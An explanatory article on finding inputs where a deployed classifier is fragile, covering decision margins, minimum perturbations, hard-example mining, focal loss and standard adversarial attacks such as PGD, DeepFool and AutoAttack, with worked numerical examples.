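# Finding the inputs on which a deployed classifier is most fragile

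## What makes an input fragile for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a digit reader labels a small image with a numeral from 0 to 9, and a spam filter labels a message "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters using examples that people have already sorted into classes. Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance with a single number, its accuracy, which is the share of examples not used in training for which its answer matches the recorded class.

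A digit reader with 99% accuracy misreads one image in a hundred, but that average does not show which one, or how many of the other ninety-nine it would misread after a slight change of lighting. Once an organisation deploys a classifier, meaning it starts acting on the classifier's answers, those inputs can matter more than the average. Researchers have developed several families of methods for finding them. These methods do not all look for the same thing, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

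### Scores, confidence and loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The number for the winning class is the classifier's confidence. If "cat" outscores "dog" by 2 and there are no other classes, the classifier's confidence in "cat" is about 0.88. Softmax does not guarantee that answers with 0.88 confidence are right 88% of the time.

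Training also needs a loss, which measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value of the recorded class. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the recorded class is "cat" and 2.13 if it is "dog".

The recorded label is the one somebody assigned, which may not be the true class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) represent the true class with an imaginary "labelling oracle", a function that returns an input's true class, or a special "garbage" answer if the input belongs to no class. Since nobody has such an oracle, they used a group of people in their experiments and counted a new label only if at least roughly 70% of the group agreed on it.

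### The boundary and the distance to it

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines a point as lying on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains inputs that the classifier puts in different classes. For two classes, the boundary is the set of inputs where their scores tie.

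Two quantities measure how close an input is to getting a different label: the gap between the top two scores, and the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the label. The literature calls both "margin", and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists a third use, for distances inside the network's hidden layers. It is clearest to keep "margin" for the gap in scores and to call the smallest change the minimum perturbation.

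A linear classifier shows how the two relate. Let an input be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let class A outscore class B by

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

The classifier answers A where f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive and B where it is negative, so its boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) note in *DeepFool* that the shortest path from a point x to the boundary is perpendicular to it and has length |f(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector w. Here w = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5. At the point (3, 4), f is 20, so the boundary is 4 away. At (1, 1), f is only 2, so the boundary is 0.4 away, at the point (0.76, 0.68).

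That 0.4 is a straight-line distance, the l2 norm of the change. The change can also be measured with other norms. The l-infinity norm counts only the largest change to any single coordinate, the l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the l0 norm counts how many coordinates changed. The numerator |f(x)| is the same under l1, l2 and l-infinity, and only the norm of w in the denominator differs.

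| Ruler | Divide f by | Distance of (1, 1) | Nearest boundary point | Distance of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | largest weight, 4 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 5 |
| l2 | length of w, 5 | 0.4 | (0.76, 0.68) | 4 |
| l-infinity | sum of weights, 7 | about 0.29 | (0.71, 0.71) | about 2.86 |

The l-infinity distance is smaller than the l2 distance because it counts only the largest change to any coordinate, while the l2 distance counts every change. The smallest l-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary therefore lowers both coordinates by 2/7. The smallest l2 perturbation changes the coordinate with the larger weight more, by 0.32 on the second coordinate compared with 0.24 on the first.

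The difference between the l2 and l-infinity distances to the boundary is slight with two coordinates but very large with thousands. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight has size 1, the pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the margin is 2. The l2 distance is then about 0.036, while the l-infinity distance is 2/3,072, or about 0.0007. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, so changing one value in six by a single level would be enough to reach the boundary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes this sort of effect, in which many changes too small to notice all push the score the same way, as one potential cause of the fragility of image classifiers.

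### Wrong, unstable, confusable

A "fragile" input may mean one that the classifier gets wrong, one that it gets right but where a small change to the input would flip the answer, or one that it can barely distinguish from an input of another class. Each meaning leads to a different search problem.

To find **wrong answers**, one searches a finite set of labelled inputs for those with the highest loss against their recorded labels. These are the hard examples, and they can only be inputs that somebody has collected and labelled.

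To find **unstable answers**, one fixes an input x and looks over all the changes δ that leave x + δ a legitimate input (pixel values between 0 and 1, for instance). The aim is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to answer(x + δ) ≠ answer(x).

Repeating this for many inputs and sorting by the size of δ puts the most fragile first. An input that someone has deliberately altered to produce a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The version above, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use, compares the new answer with the classifier's original answer, so it needs no label. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the new answer to differ from the true label, so an input the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. The two versions give the same distance whenever the classifier's original answer is correct. Nobody can find the smallest δ exactly for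 neural networks in general, so any flip that an attack algorithm finds gives only an upper limit on the true distance.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) classifies inputs by the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. It uses two thresholds because people differ over which changes they notice. An input is attackable if its minimum perturbation is below a strict threshold (0.05 in the main experiment) and robust if it is above a generous one (0.39). Inputs in the wide band between the two are neither. An input is "universally attackable" if it is attackable for every model in a set. Other inputs may be attackable for one model but not another, so a list of fragile inputs for one classifier may not hold for its replacement.

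One finds **confusable inputs** by searching for pairs of items that are recorded as belonging to different classes but that the model scores as most similar. In face verification and text retrieval, an item recorded as a non-match that the model still scores as very similar is called a hard negative.

The linear classifier has confusable inputs too. The points (1, 1) and (5, −2) are 5 units apart, yet f is 2 at both because the line between them is parallel to the boundary. If the true class depends on movement in that direction, the classifier can't detect the change. Something similar happens in neural networks. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs) without changing the network's hidden activations.

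A classifier can be wrong on an input and still be stable there, as it would be at (3, 4) if that point truly belonged to class B. Making a classifier more stable can also make it confuse more inputs from different classes. Suppose the nearest input to x with a different true class is at distance ε*. A classifier that labels x correctly and keeps the same answer at every distance up to some value larger than ε* must misclassify that neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by altering 100 test images to try to make people read a different digit. With l-infinity changes of up to 0.4, people switched their reading for 37% of the images altered by an algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 would move its answer off the recorded digit. On images altered within that limit,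 it agreed with the human readers 60% of the time when an algorithm had made the changes and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand. The guarantee covered only the classifier's answer, so it still held when the true class changed. MNIST was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness of this kind, so extending the result to richer images rested more on argument than on measurement.

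Almost any image that an ordinary network classifies correctly has the decision boundary close by in many directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image they located a near point on the boundary, then another in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. The training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training, in which developers train on deliberately altered inputs, pushed the boundary further out. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, argue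 that ranking inputs by distance may not mean much when every input is vulnerable, but becomes useful for robustly trained models, where only some inputs are.

### Why confidence is not distance

Margins are cheap, since one run of the classifier produces them, and minimum perturbations are expensive. It would be convenient if a low margin simply meant a short distance. For the linear classifier it does, because every margin is divided by the same 5. In a neural network the divisor changes from place to place. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate the distance as

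distance ≈ margin / length of the gradient of the margin,

where the gradient measures how steeply the gap between the two scores changes as the input moves. Take two inputs, each with a margin of 2. Where the gradient has length 5, the boundary is about 0.4 away; where it has length 20, about 0.1. With two classes the confidence is 88% in both cases, and one input is four times as fragile as the other.

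Even without curvature, rescaling the scores can change the margin and confidence without changing an input's distance from the boundary. Multiplying every score of the linear classifier by ten raises the margin at (1, 1) from 2 to 20 and the confidence from 88% to within a few billionths of certainty, but the boundary doesn't move, so (1, 1) is still 0.4 from it.

The gradient formula is a straight-line extrapolation, so it is reliable only over short distances. Burfitt and colleagues observed that in networks trained well past their best test performance, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had loss gradients so small that the computer often recorded them as zero. A gradient-based search then has no direction to follow.

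Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if sorting inputs by margin gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the boundary. They prove that a cut-off on the margin can perfectly separate fragile from robust inputs, at every perturbation size, if and only if the model is margin-consistent. Whether a given network comes close to having this property has to be measured.

### What changes in deployment

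Live inputs arrive without labels. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that feedback on recent predictions is often late or incomplete. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that labels from deployed models tend to be scarce and costly. Without labels, testers cannot search for the inputs with the highest loss, or report confusable pairs, since they don't know which items differ in class. They can still search for unstable answers, because that only requires comparing the classifier's own answers. But Ngnawé and colleagues consider attacking every incoming input too slow for real-time use. Many testers also have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and read answers but cannot see parameters or gradients. They have to find the distance at which an answer changes by trial.

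The inputs also drift, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their vocabulary, and the classifier then receives data unlike its training examples. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) distinguishes methods for detecting covariate shift, a change in the inputs, from methods for detecting label shift, a change in how common each class is. Distance from the boundary offers little protection against drift. The linear classifier gives the point (30, 40) a margin of 245 and puts it 49 units from the boundary, and would do so even if every training example lay within 5 units of the origin. The input would then be extremely safe by the standard of instability, though no training example would support the classifier's answer.

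### Labels that are wrong

Label noise is any mismatch between an input's recorded label and its true class. The term also covers inputs with several defensible answers, only one of which is recorded.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each recorded label as a noisy measurement and split its error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as fatigue. One of their difficult items is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. Label errors may therefore be unevenly spread across inputs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes the general case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the input.

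This noise affects any search that uses recorded labels, because a high loss means only that the classifier and the recorded label disagree. If the true class of the earlier point (3, 4) is A but an annotator recorded B, the loss there is 20. A real mistake by the classifier at (1, 1), where the true class is B, has a loss of only 2.13. The labeling error's loss is about nine times larger because the classifier strongly favors the correct class at (3, 4). Similarly, two photographs of one person filed under two names will rank near the top of any list of the most similar "different" people.

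Discarding every high-loss example is not a solution. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) divides "hard" data into mislabelled, outlying and merely atypical examples, and *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that using the usual metrics to remove wrong labels can also remove correctly labelled hard examples, which carry valuable information about the data.

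## How does hard-example mining find difficult inputs in labelled data?

In hard-example mining, engineers train a classifier on part of their labelled data, score it on all of the data, add the items it handled worst to the training set, and retrain, repeating until the results stop improving. They have searched for hard examples this way since at least the mid-1990s, mostly to improve training and only incidentally to learn about a finished classifier.

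### False alarms in the search for faces

The mining loop comes from object detection, where a detector often cuts a photograph into many overlapping windows and classifies each one as an object or as background. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, built a face detector that slid a window of 19 by 19 pixels across an image, resized the image to catch faces of other sizes, and classified every window as "face" or "non-face". A photograph of 320 by 240 pixels has 67,044 such windows at one size, and if it shows one person, nearly all of them are background. A classifier that wrongly flagged one background window in a thousand would be about 99.9% accurate but would still report about 67 false faces.

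Sung and Poggio used their face detector's own mistakes to find non-face training examples, which were harder to collect than faces because a window can contain anything. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) describe the method in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*. Sung and Poggio started with about 1,000 mugshots and trained the detector on all the face examples and a small random set of background windows. They then ran the detector, added the background windows that it classified as faces to the training set, and trained again. This method became known as bootstrapping. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade applied it to a neural network in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* because it avoided having to pick by hand a set of non-faces that covers everything a non-face can look like.

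Bootstrapping later became known as hard negative mining, where a "negative" is an example of the background class. Felzenszwalb and colleagues gave it a firmer theoretical basis for one type of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM's training loss is exactly zero for any example that lies on the correct side of the boundary by more than a fixed margin. Removing such an example doesn't change the trained classifier, so the algorithm can train on a small set, drop the examples that are correctly classified beyond the margin, add examples from the full data that violate the margin, and repeat. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Felzenszwalb's group proved that a form of this procedure arrives at the same classifier as training on the entire dataset. Engineers who mined for other models, such as early neural networks, had no such proof and usually ran the loop only once.

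### Mining within each training step

This loop is awkward for deep neural networks. Training one takes hundreds of thousands of updates, each computed from a small batch of examples, and freezing the network between updates to search the data would slow training down. Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, therefore used rules of thumb to choose its examples. A separate algorithm proposed regions of each image that might contain an object, and training drew 128 regions at random from two images, a quarter of them objects. The background regions had to overlap a real object by at least 10%, on the theory that the most confusing background lies close to objects.

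The method that Shrivastava and colleagues introduced, online hard example mining (OHEM), replaced these rules with the loss itself. Each update goes as follows:

1. The network takes two images, with about 4,000 proposed regions between them.
2. It classifies every region, and the algorithm computes each region's loss.
3. Within each image, the algorithm picks the region with the highest loss, deletes lower-loss regions that overlap it heavily, picks the worst of those that remain, and continues until it has 64.
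4. The network's parameters change in response to these 128 regions only. The next update starts with two new images and a slightly different network.

Two regions a few pixels apart show almost the same thing and have almost the same loss, so without the deletions in step 3, the 64 worst regions could all contain the same mistake. Similarly, if a dataset has many near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames, they are likely to crowd the top of the sorted list.

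Shrivastava and colleagues measured the effect by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. OHEM raised Fast R-CNN's score from 67.2 to 69.9 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 classes of object, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO, a larger and more difficult benchmark with a stricter score. Training on batches of 2,048 regions, easy and hard alike, gave a PASCAL score of 68.7, so some of the gain came from using more regions and the remaining 1.2 points came from choosing hard ones. The gain also varied by class, with the score for bottles rising from 37.8 to 46.5 and the score for aeroplanes falling from 74.6 to 71.2. Each training update took 1.00 second with OHEM, compared with 0.57 seconds without it.

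OHEM picks regions that are hard for the network at the current point in training, and many of them may be easy by the end. To list the final detector's failures, a tester has to score the data again with it.

### Focal loss: every example counts, the easy ones very little

Some detectors skip the proposal step and classify around 100,000 locations in every image. Cross-entropy, unlike the SVM's loss, never quite reaches zero, so each easy background location still adds a little to the total, and there are an enormous number of them. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplied the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the answer improves:

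focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · ln p.

Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded class, and γ (gamma) sets how sharply easy examples lose weight. With γ = 0 the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got their best results with γ = 2, which works out as follows for an easy input and a hard one:

| Probability of recorded class | Cross-entropy | Factor (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
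|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |
| Hard divided by easy | about 22 | 81 | about 1,770 |

Suppose a batch has 1,000 of the easy inputs and one of the hard ones. Under cross-entropy, the easy inputs contribute a total loss of 105 and the hard one contributes 2.3, so almost all of the training loss comes from inputs the classifier already gets right. Under focal loss, the easy inputs contribute a total of 1.05 and the hard one contributes 1.87.

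Sorting inputs by focal loss still gives the same order as sorting by cross-entropy, because cross-entropy and the extra factor both fall as p rises. (Lin and colleagues also gave the object and background classes different fixed weights, which can change the order of inputs from different classes.) A tester who only wants to rank the inputs of a finished classifier can use ordinary cross-entropy.

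In training, a 50-layer network scored 31.1 on COCO with class-weighted cross-entropy and 34.0 with focal loss. Raising γ to 5 lowered the score to 32.2, so more emphasis on the hard examples was not always better. Lin and colleagues also tried OHEM on their detector, using a 101-layer network. Focal loss scored 36.0, while OHEM scored 32.8 at its best setting and 24.0 at its worst, which used a batch of 512 regions and a fixed ratio of one object region to three background regions. The smaller network had scored 31.1 without mining, so badly tuned mining was worse than none.

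It is less clear why OHEM did so much worse here. Lin and colleagues point out that it discards easy examples completely, whereas focal loss keeps them at a low weight. They also tried a loss that drops to zero above a certain probability, but training was unstable. Both observations suggest that a network needs some contribution from easy examples, but none of their experiments isolated that cause.

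### Dividing cells, round by round

A recent version of the loop keeps the easy examples and changes how often training draws them. *Sequential Hard Mining* (Lafarge and Koelzer, 2025) describes its use in the MIDOG 2025 challenge, a competition on microscope images of tissue. One task was to find dividing cells, which, like faces in photographs, occupy very little of an image. The other was to tell atypical dividing cells from normal ones.

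Lafarge and Koelzer gave every training example a sampling factor, which set how likely it was to appear in a batch. In the first round, the factors balanced the classes. The researchers trained several networks, compared them on validation images, and ran the best one over all the training examples. For the next round, they raised the factors of examples that this network misclassified and lowered the factors of those it classified correctly. Unlike the older hard negative mining, this covers missed cells as well as false alarms. They repeated the process until the validation score stopped improving.

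The reported F1 score for finding cells was 0.561 after the first round, 0.813 after the second and 0.818 after the third, against 0.767 for the competition's baseline. F1 combines the share of detections that are real cells with the share of real cells that are detected. For recognising atypical cells, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) rose from 0.718 to 0.846 in two rounds, against a baseline of 0.793.

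These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same validation images were also used to choose each round's network and set the cut-offs. On the competition's hidden preliminary test, the second task's score was 0.812, which is lower than on the validation images but still above the baseline. Lafarge and Koelzer give no hidden-test score for finding cells. They also report no control in which later rounds kept the original balanced sampling, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from mining. A big jump after the first round is plausible. Balanced batches contain a much higher proportion of dividing cells than real tissue, so a network trained on them will tend to raise false alarms when it scans whole images. The second round then concentrates on these mistakes.

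### A hard set belongs to a model

In all of these methods, what counts as hard depends on the model used for scoring. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of model matters. It uses Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, language models that write out answers and so are not classifiers in the sense used so far, but the selection works the same way. Each model attempted each problem 16 times, with some randomness in its answers, and a problem counted as hard for a model if all 16 of its attempts failed.

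| Benchmark | Hard for OLMo-2-7B | Hard for Qwen3-8B | Problems screened for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4,046 | 1,991 | 12,000 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 230 | 122 | 7,473 |
| SciKnowEval (four-choice science questions) | 493 | 1,003 | 3,721 |
| ToolAlpaca (calls to software tools) | 471 | 467 | 3,584 |

OLMo's hard set is twice the size of Qwen's on competition mathematics, but the order reverses on the science questions, so neither model has the larger hard set on both. Deshmukh and colleagues did not keep the number of problems they screened for OLMo, so some of the difference could come from screening different numbers of problems for each model. Even where the counts are similar, as on ToolAlpaca, the two models may not fail on the same problems.

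A high average can hide problems that a model never solves. In the GSM8K row, Qwen got 94.9% of all its attempts right but failed every attempt at 122 problems. Some of these problems may be on the list by chance. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it 16 times in a row, and another 16 attempts might take that problem off the list. Chance explains less of the failure on the science questions. A model that guessed among four options would fail all 16 attempts on only about 1% of questions, but Qwen did so on 27%. On most of those, it must have consistently preferred options that the answer key marks as wrong.

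A list of hard inputs, like a list of unstable ones, may not apply to a classifier's replacement, so someone has to score the data again after retraining or switching to another vendor's model.

### When retraining on the hard inputs hurts

Hard-example mining improved object detection on data where background examples outnumber objects by up to 100,000 to one and most of the easy examples are redundant. Training a classifier on its own errors may not help when the data lack these properties.

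Deshmukh and colleagues trained their two models only on their hard sets, then tested them on ordinary problems from the same benchmarks. They compared their own training method with four existing ones. All four existing methods left accuracy on the ordinary problems below that of the untrained model. Accuracy fell from the start under two of them, and rose at first and then fell under the other two. The measure of accuracy on ordinary problems was 0.916 when the model learned from its own failed attempts, corrected with the smallest possible edit, and 0.744 when it learned from reference solutions unrelated to its attempts. This difference may not carry over to classifiers, which learn from labels rather than written solutions. The general risk that training only on failures reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs seems likely to carry over.

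Wrong labels can also undermine retraining, because mining treats the recorded label as true. Suppose an annotator mislabels an input and the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99. The recorded class then gets at most 0.01. Compared with a correctly labelled input whose class gets 0.9, an input at 0.01 has about 44 times the cross-entropy loss and about 4,300 times the focal loss with γ = 2. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers. Emphasising large errors is desirable when labels are clean, but when they are noisy it gives the most weight to the annotator's mistakes.

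### What sorting by loss leaves out

Mining can find a difficult input only if that input is in the labelled data and gets a score. Fast R-CNN's overlap rule kept distant background out of training, and Shrivastava and colleagues call this rule suboptimal because it ignored some infrequent but difficult and important regions. Mining can also rank pairs of items, such as two photographs of different people. There are far more candidate pairs than single items, so the choice of which to score matters even more.

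Ranking by loss also misses inputs that the model classifies correctly but would misclassify after a small change. If the point (1, 1) belongs to class A, the linear classifier with its scores multiplied by ten has a very low loss there, so the point would rank near the bottom of any list of hard examples even though the boundary is only 0.4 away.

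## How does adversarial search find the smallest change that flips an answer?

Adversarial search starts from an input x that the classifier gets right and uses the classifier itself to find a small change that moves x across its boundary. Ranking labelled data by loss cannot show that the point (1, 1) lies only 0.4 from the linear classifier's boundary, because it doesn't move the input until the answer changes.

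Researchers state the problem in two ways. The minimum-norm version is the one given earlier, which looks for the smallest change δ that flips the answer. The fixed-budget version sets a size ε in advance and looks for any change within it that produces a wrong answer, usually by making the loss against the correct class y as large as possible:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm search gives each input a distance, which a tester can use to rank inputs. A fixed-budget search gives only a yes or no for each input, though a tester can run it at several budget sizes to narrow down the distance.

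Neither problem has a general formula for its solution. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, point out that the minimum-norm problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier with many classes, so a search can settle on a solution that isn't the smallest. The changes that turn a 3 into an 8 form one region and those that turn it into a 5 form another, so a search that moves toward the first region may miss a smaller change in the second. With a linear classifier, one can solve the problem once per wrong class and keep the smallest change. In a deep network, even the search for a single wrong class can get stuck on a change that isn't the smallest.

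Random search is a poor way to find small changes that flip a label. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to correctly classified images and found the labels very stable, although small designed distortions had fooled the same networks. This is mostly because, in an image with 3,072 numbers, a random direction typically has only about 1/55 of its length along the direction that lowers the margin fastest, so a random change has to be about 55 times as long as the best one. Most attacks therefore use the gradient to find that direction.

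### One step along the gradient, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method in 2014. It changes the input once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel moves up or down by ε, the most the l-infinity limit allows.

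The linear classifier answers A at the point (1, 1), where f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 equals 2, and the loss rises as f falls. Both weights are positive, so the method lowers both coordinates by ε, and f becomes 2 − 7ε. The answer is still A at ε = 0.25, where f is 0.25, but has flipped by ε = 0.3, where f is −0.1. The answer changes at ε = 2/7, or about 0.286, which is exactly the l-infinity distance from the point to the decision boundary.

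One step is exact here because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes along the way, so a single large step relies on a slope that may no longer hold where the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

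δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ loss(x + δₜ₋₁, y))).

Here α is the step size, and proj ("project") clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. The search starts from a random change within that limit, so repeated runs can follow different paths. Bartoldson and colleagues altered their training images using ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255. In an ordinary image file, this changes each pixel by up to two brightness levels per step and eight in total.

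A one-step attack can make a fragile network look robust. Networks trained only against one-step attacks sometimes undergo "catastrophic overfitting", in which they become immune to the one-step attack while PGD still breaks them almost completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that one strong, low-compute training method failed this way in about half of its runs.

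### Aiming for the boundary itself

PGD pushes the loss up and does not try to keep the change small. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, goes for the nearest boundary. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, jumps to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats until the answer changes. With two classes and margin f, each step is

δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

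From (1, 1), the step is −2 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.24, −0.32), which lands on the boundary at (0.76, 0.68). With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the margin over that rival by the length of the margin's gradient, then steps towards the closest.

A curved example shows why DeepFool has to repeat its step. Suppose the input is a single number and the margin is f(x) = x² − 2, starting at x = 3. The nearest boundary is at √2, a distance of 1.59. The margin is 7 and the gradient is 6, so the first step has length 1.17 and ends at 1.83. The next steps reach 1.46, 1.415 and 1.414. (With one input number, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.) The quick estimate of distance, margin divided by gradient length, is the length of the first step, which here is about a quarter too small. With many input numbers, DeepFool can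 also reach the boundary at a place that isn't the nearest, because each step is the shortest route only for the approximation at that step.

Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement that the answer must flip with a penalty for its not having flipped:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(Z_y − Z_other, 0).

Z_y is the score of the correct class at x + δ, and Z_other is the highest score among the other classes. The penalty equals the margin while the answer is right and drops to zero once it is wrong. The constant c sets the trade-off between the size of the change and the penalty. For the earlier linear classifier at (1, 1), a change of length t in the best direction lowers the margin by 5t, so the quantity to minimise is t² + c(2 − 5t) until the margin reaches zero. If c is 0.1, the best t is 0.25, which leaves a margin of 0.75 and does not flip the answer. The minimum reaches the boundary, at t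 = 0.4, only when c is at least 0.16.

The search therefore has to find a suitable c. Tabacof and Valle, whose attack predates Carlini and Wagner's, start with a tiny c and double it until the attack succeeds. They then bisect between the largest value known to fail and the smallest known to succeed. The choice of c matters more in their version because their penalty is the cross-entropy towards a chosen wrong class. This never reaches zero, so too large a c keeps pushing the input well past the boundary. They choose that class arbitrarily because trying every ImageNet class would take too much computation, so some of their distortions are probably larger than necessary.

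### Four attacks in sequence

All of these methods have settings, such as step size, number of steps and c, and poor settings make a classifier look safer than it is. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to take the choice away from the tester. It runs four attacks with fixed rules:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and returns to the best point so far.
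2. **APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio.** The procedure is the same, but the loss is −(Z_y − Z_other) / (Z₁ − Z₃), where Z₁ and Z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the top class is correct, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if the scores are 500, 300 and 100. The standard version aims at several wrong classes in turn.
3. **Fast Adaptive Boundary.** Like DeepFool, this minimum-norm attack steps to a linear approximation of the boundary. It also keeps pulling the altered input back towards the original to shorten the change.
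4. **Square Attack.** This alters square patches at random and keeps the alterations that help. It needs no gradients, so it also suits testers who have only black-box access.

AutoAttack tries its next attack on an input only if the previous ones failed, so robust classifiers take more computation to test. Scionis and colleagues counted queries (forward or backward passes through the network) and found that AutoAttack used fewer than 200 per image on a CIFAR-10 model that it broke completely and more than 7,500 on one of the most robust models. On the models in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the last two attacks broke no inputs that the two versions of APGD had missed.

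### Why a failed search proves nothing

Anyone can check the altered input from a successful attack, but a failed attack shows only that that particular search, with its settings, did not find a change. The distance an attack reports is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum perturbation, which can be much smaller.

Rescaling the scores does not change any distances, but it can make a search fail. Multiplying both scores of the linear classifier by a hundred raises the margin at (1, 1) to 200 and makes the softmax value of the losing class about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks usually run on. The computer rounds it to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy zero, so neither the gradient sign method nor PGD moves the input. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a careless tester would conclude from it that no change flips the answer. The Carlini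 and Wagner penalty and the difference-of-logits ratio work on the scores directly, so this rescaling does not stop them.

Masking happens in published defences too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its "best known" accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attacks tried on that model. In the copy of 2 April 2026, a model using MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. When evaluators used a smooth stand-in for the operator to compute gradients, APGD lowered the model's accuracy to 73.10%, and it fell to second place. Another model dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with images made against the network it was built from. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, partly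 because evaluators ran Square Attack thirty times from different starting points.

Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness by a lot, as evaluators found by adapting the attack to the particular defence. RobustBench welcomes these adaptive evaluations as a complement to AutoAttack. It also warns that defences which rely on randomness or on an optimisation inside the classifier often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

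### From single distances to a curve

Once an attack has produced a distance d(x) for every labelled test input, the tester can plot how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. Scionis and colleagues define this robustness-perturbation curve as

ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with d(x) > ε,

where an input that the classifier already gets wrong has d(x) = 0. Suppose five inputs have distances 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The curve starts at 80%, is at 40% when ε = 0.5, and reaches zero at ε = 1.5. The area under it is 0.6, which is also the average of the five distances. Since each distance is an upper bound, the true curve lies on or below the plotted one.

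Most benchmarks report one point on this curve, called robust accuracy at ε, where ε is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity. RobustBench includes an ordinary network with no defence, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0.0% at that perturbation size. Only smaller perturbations can show which of its inputs are more fragile than others.

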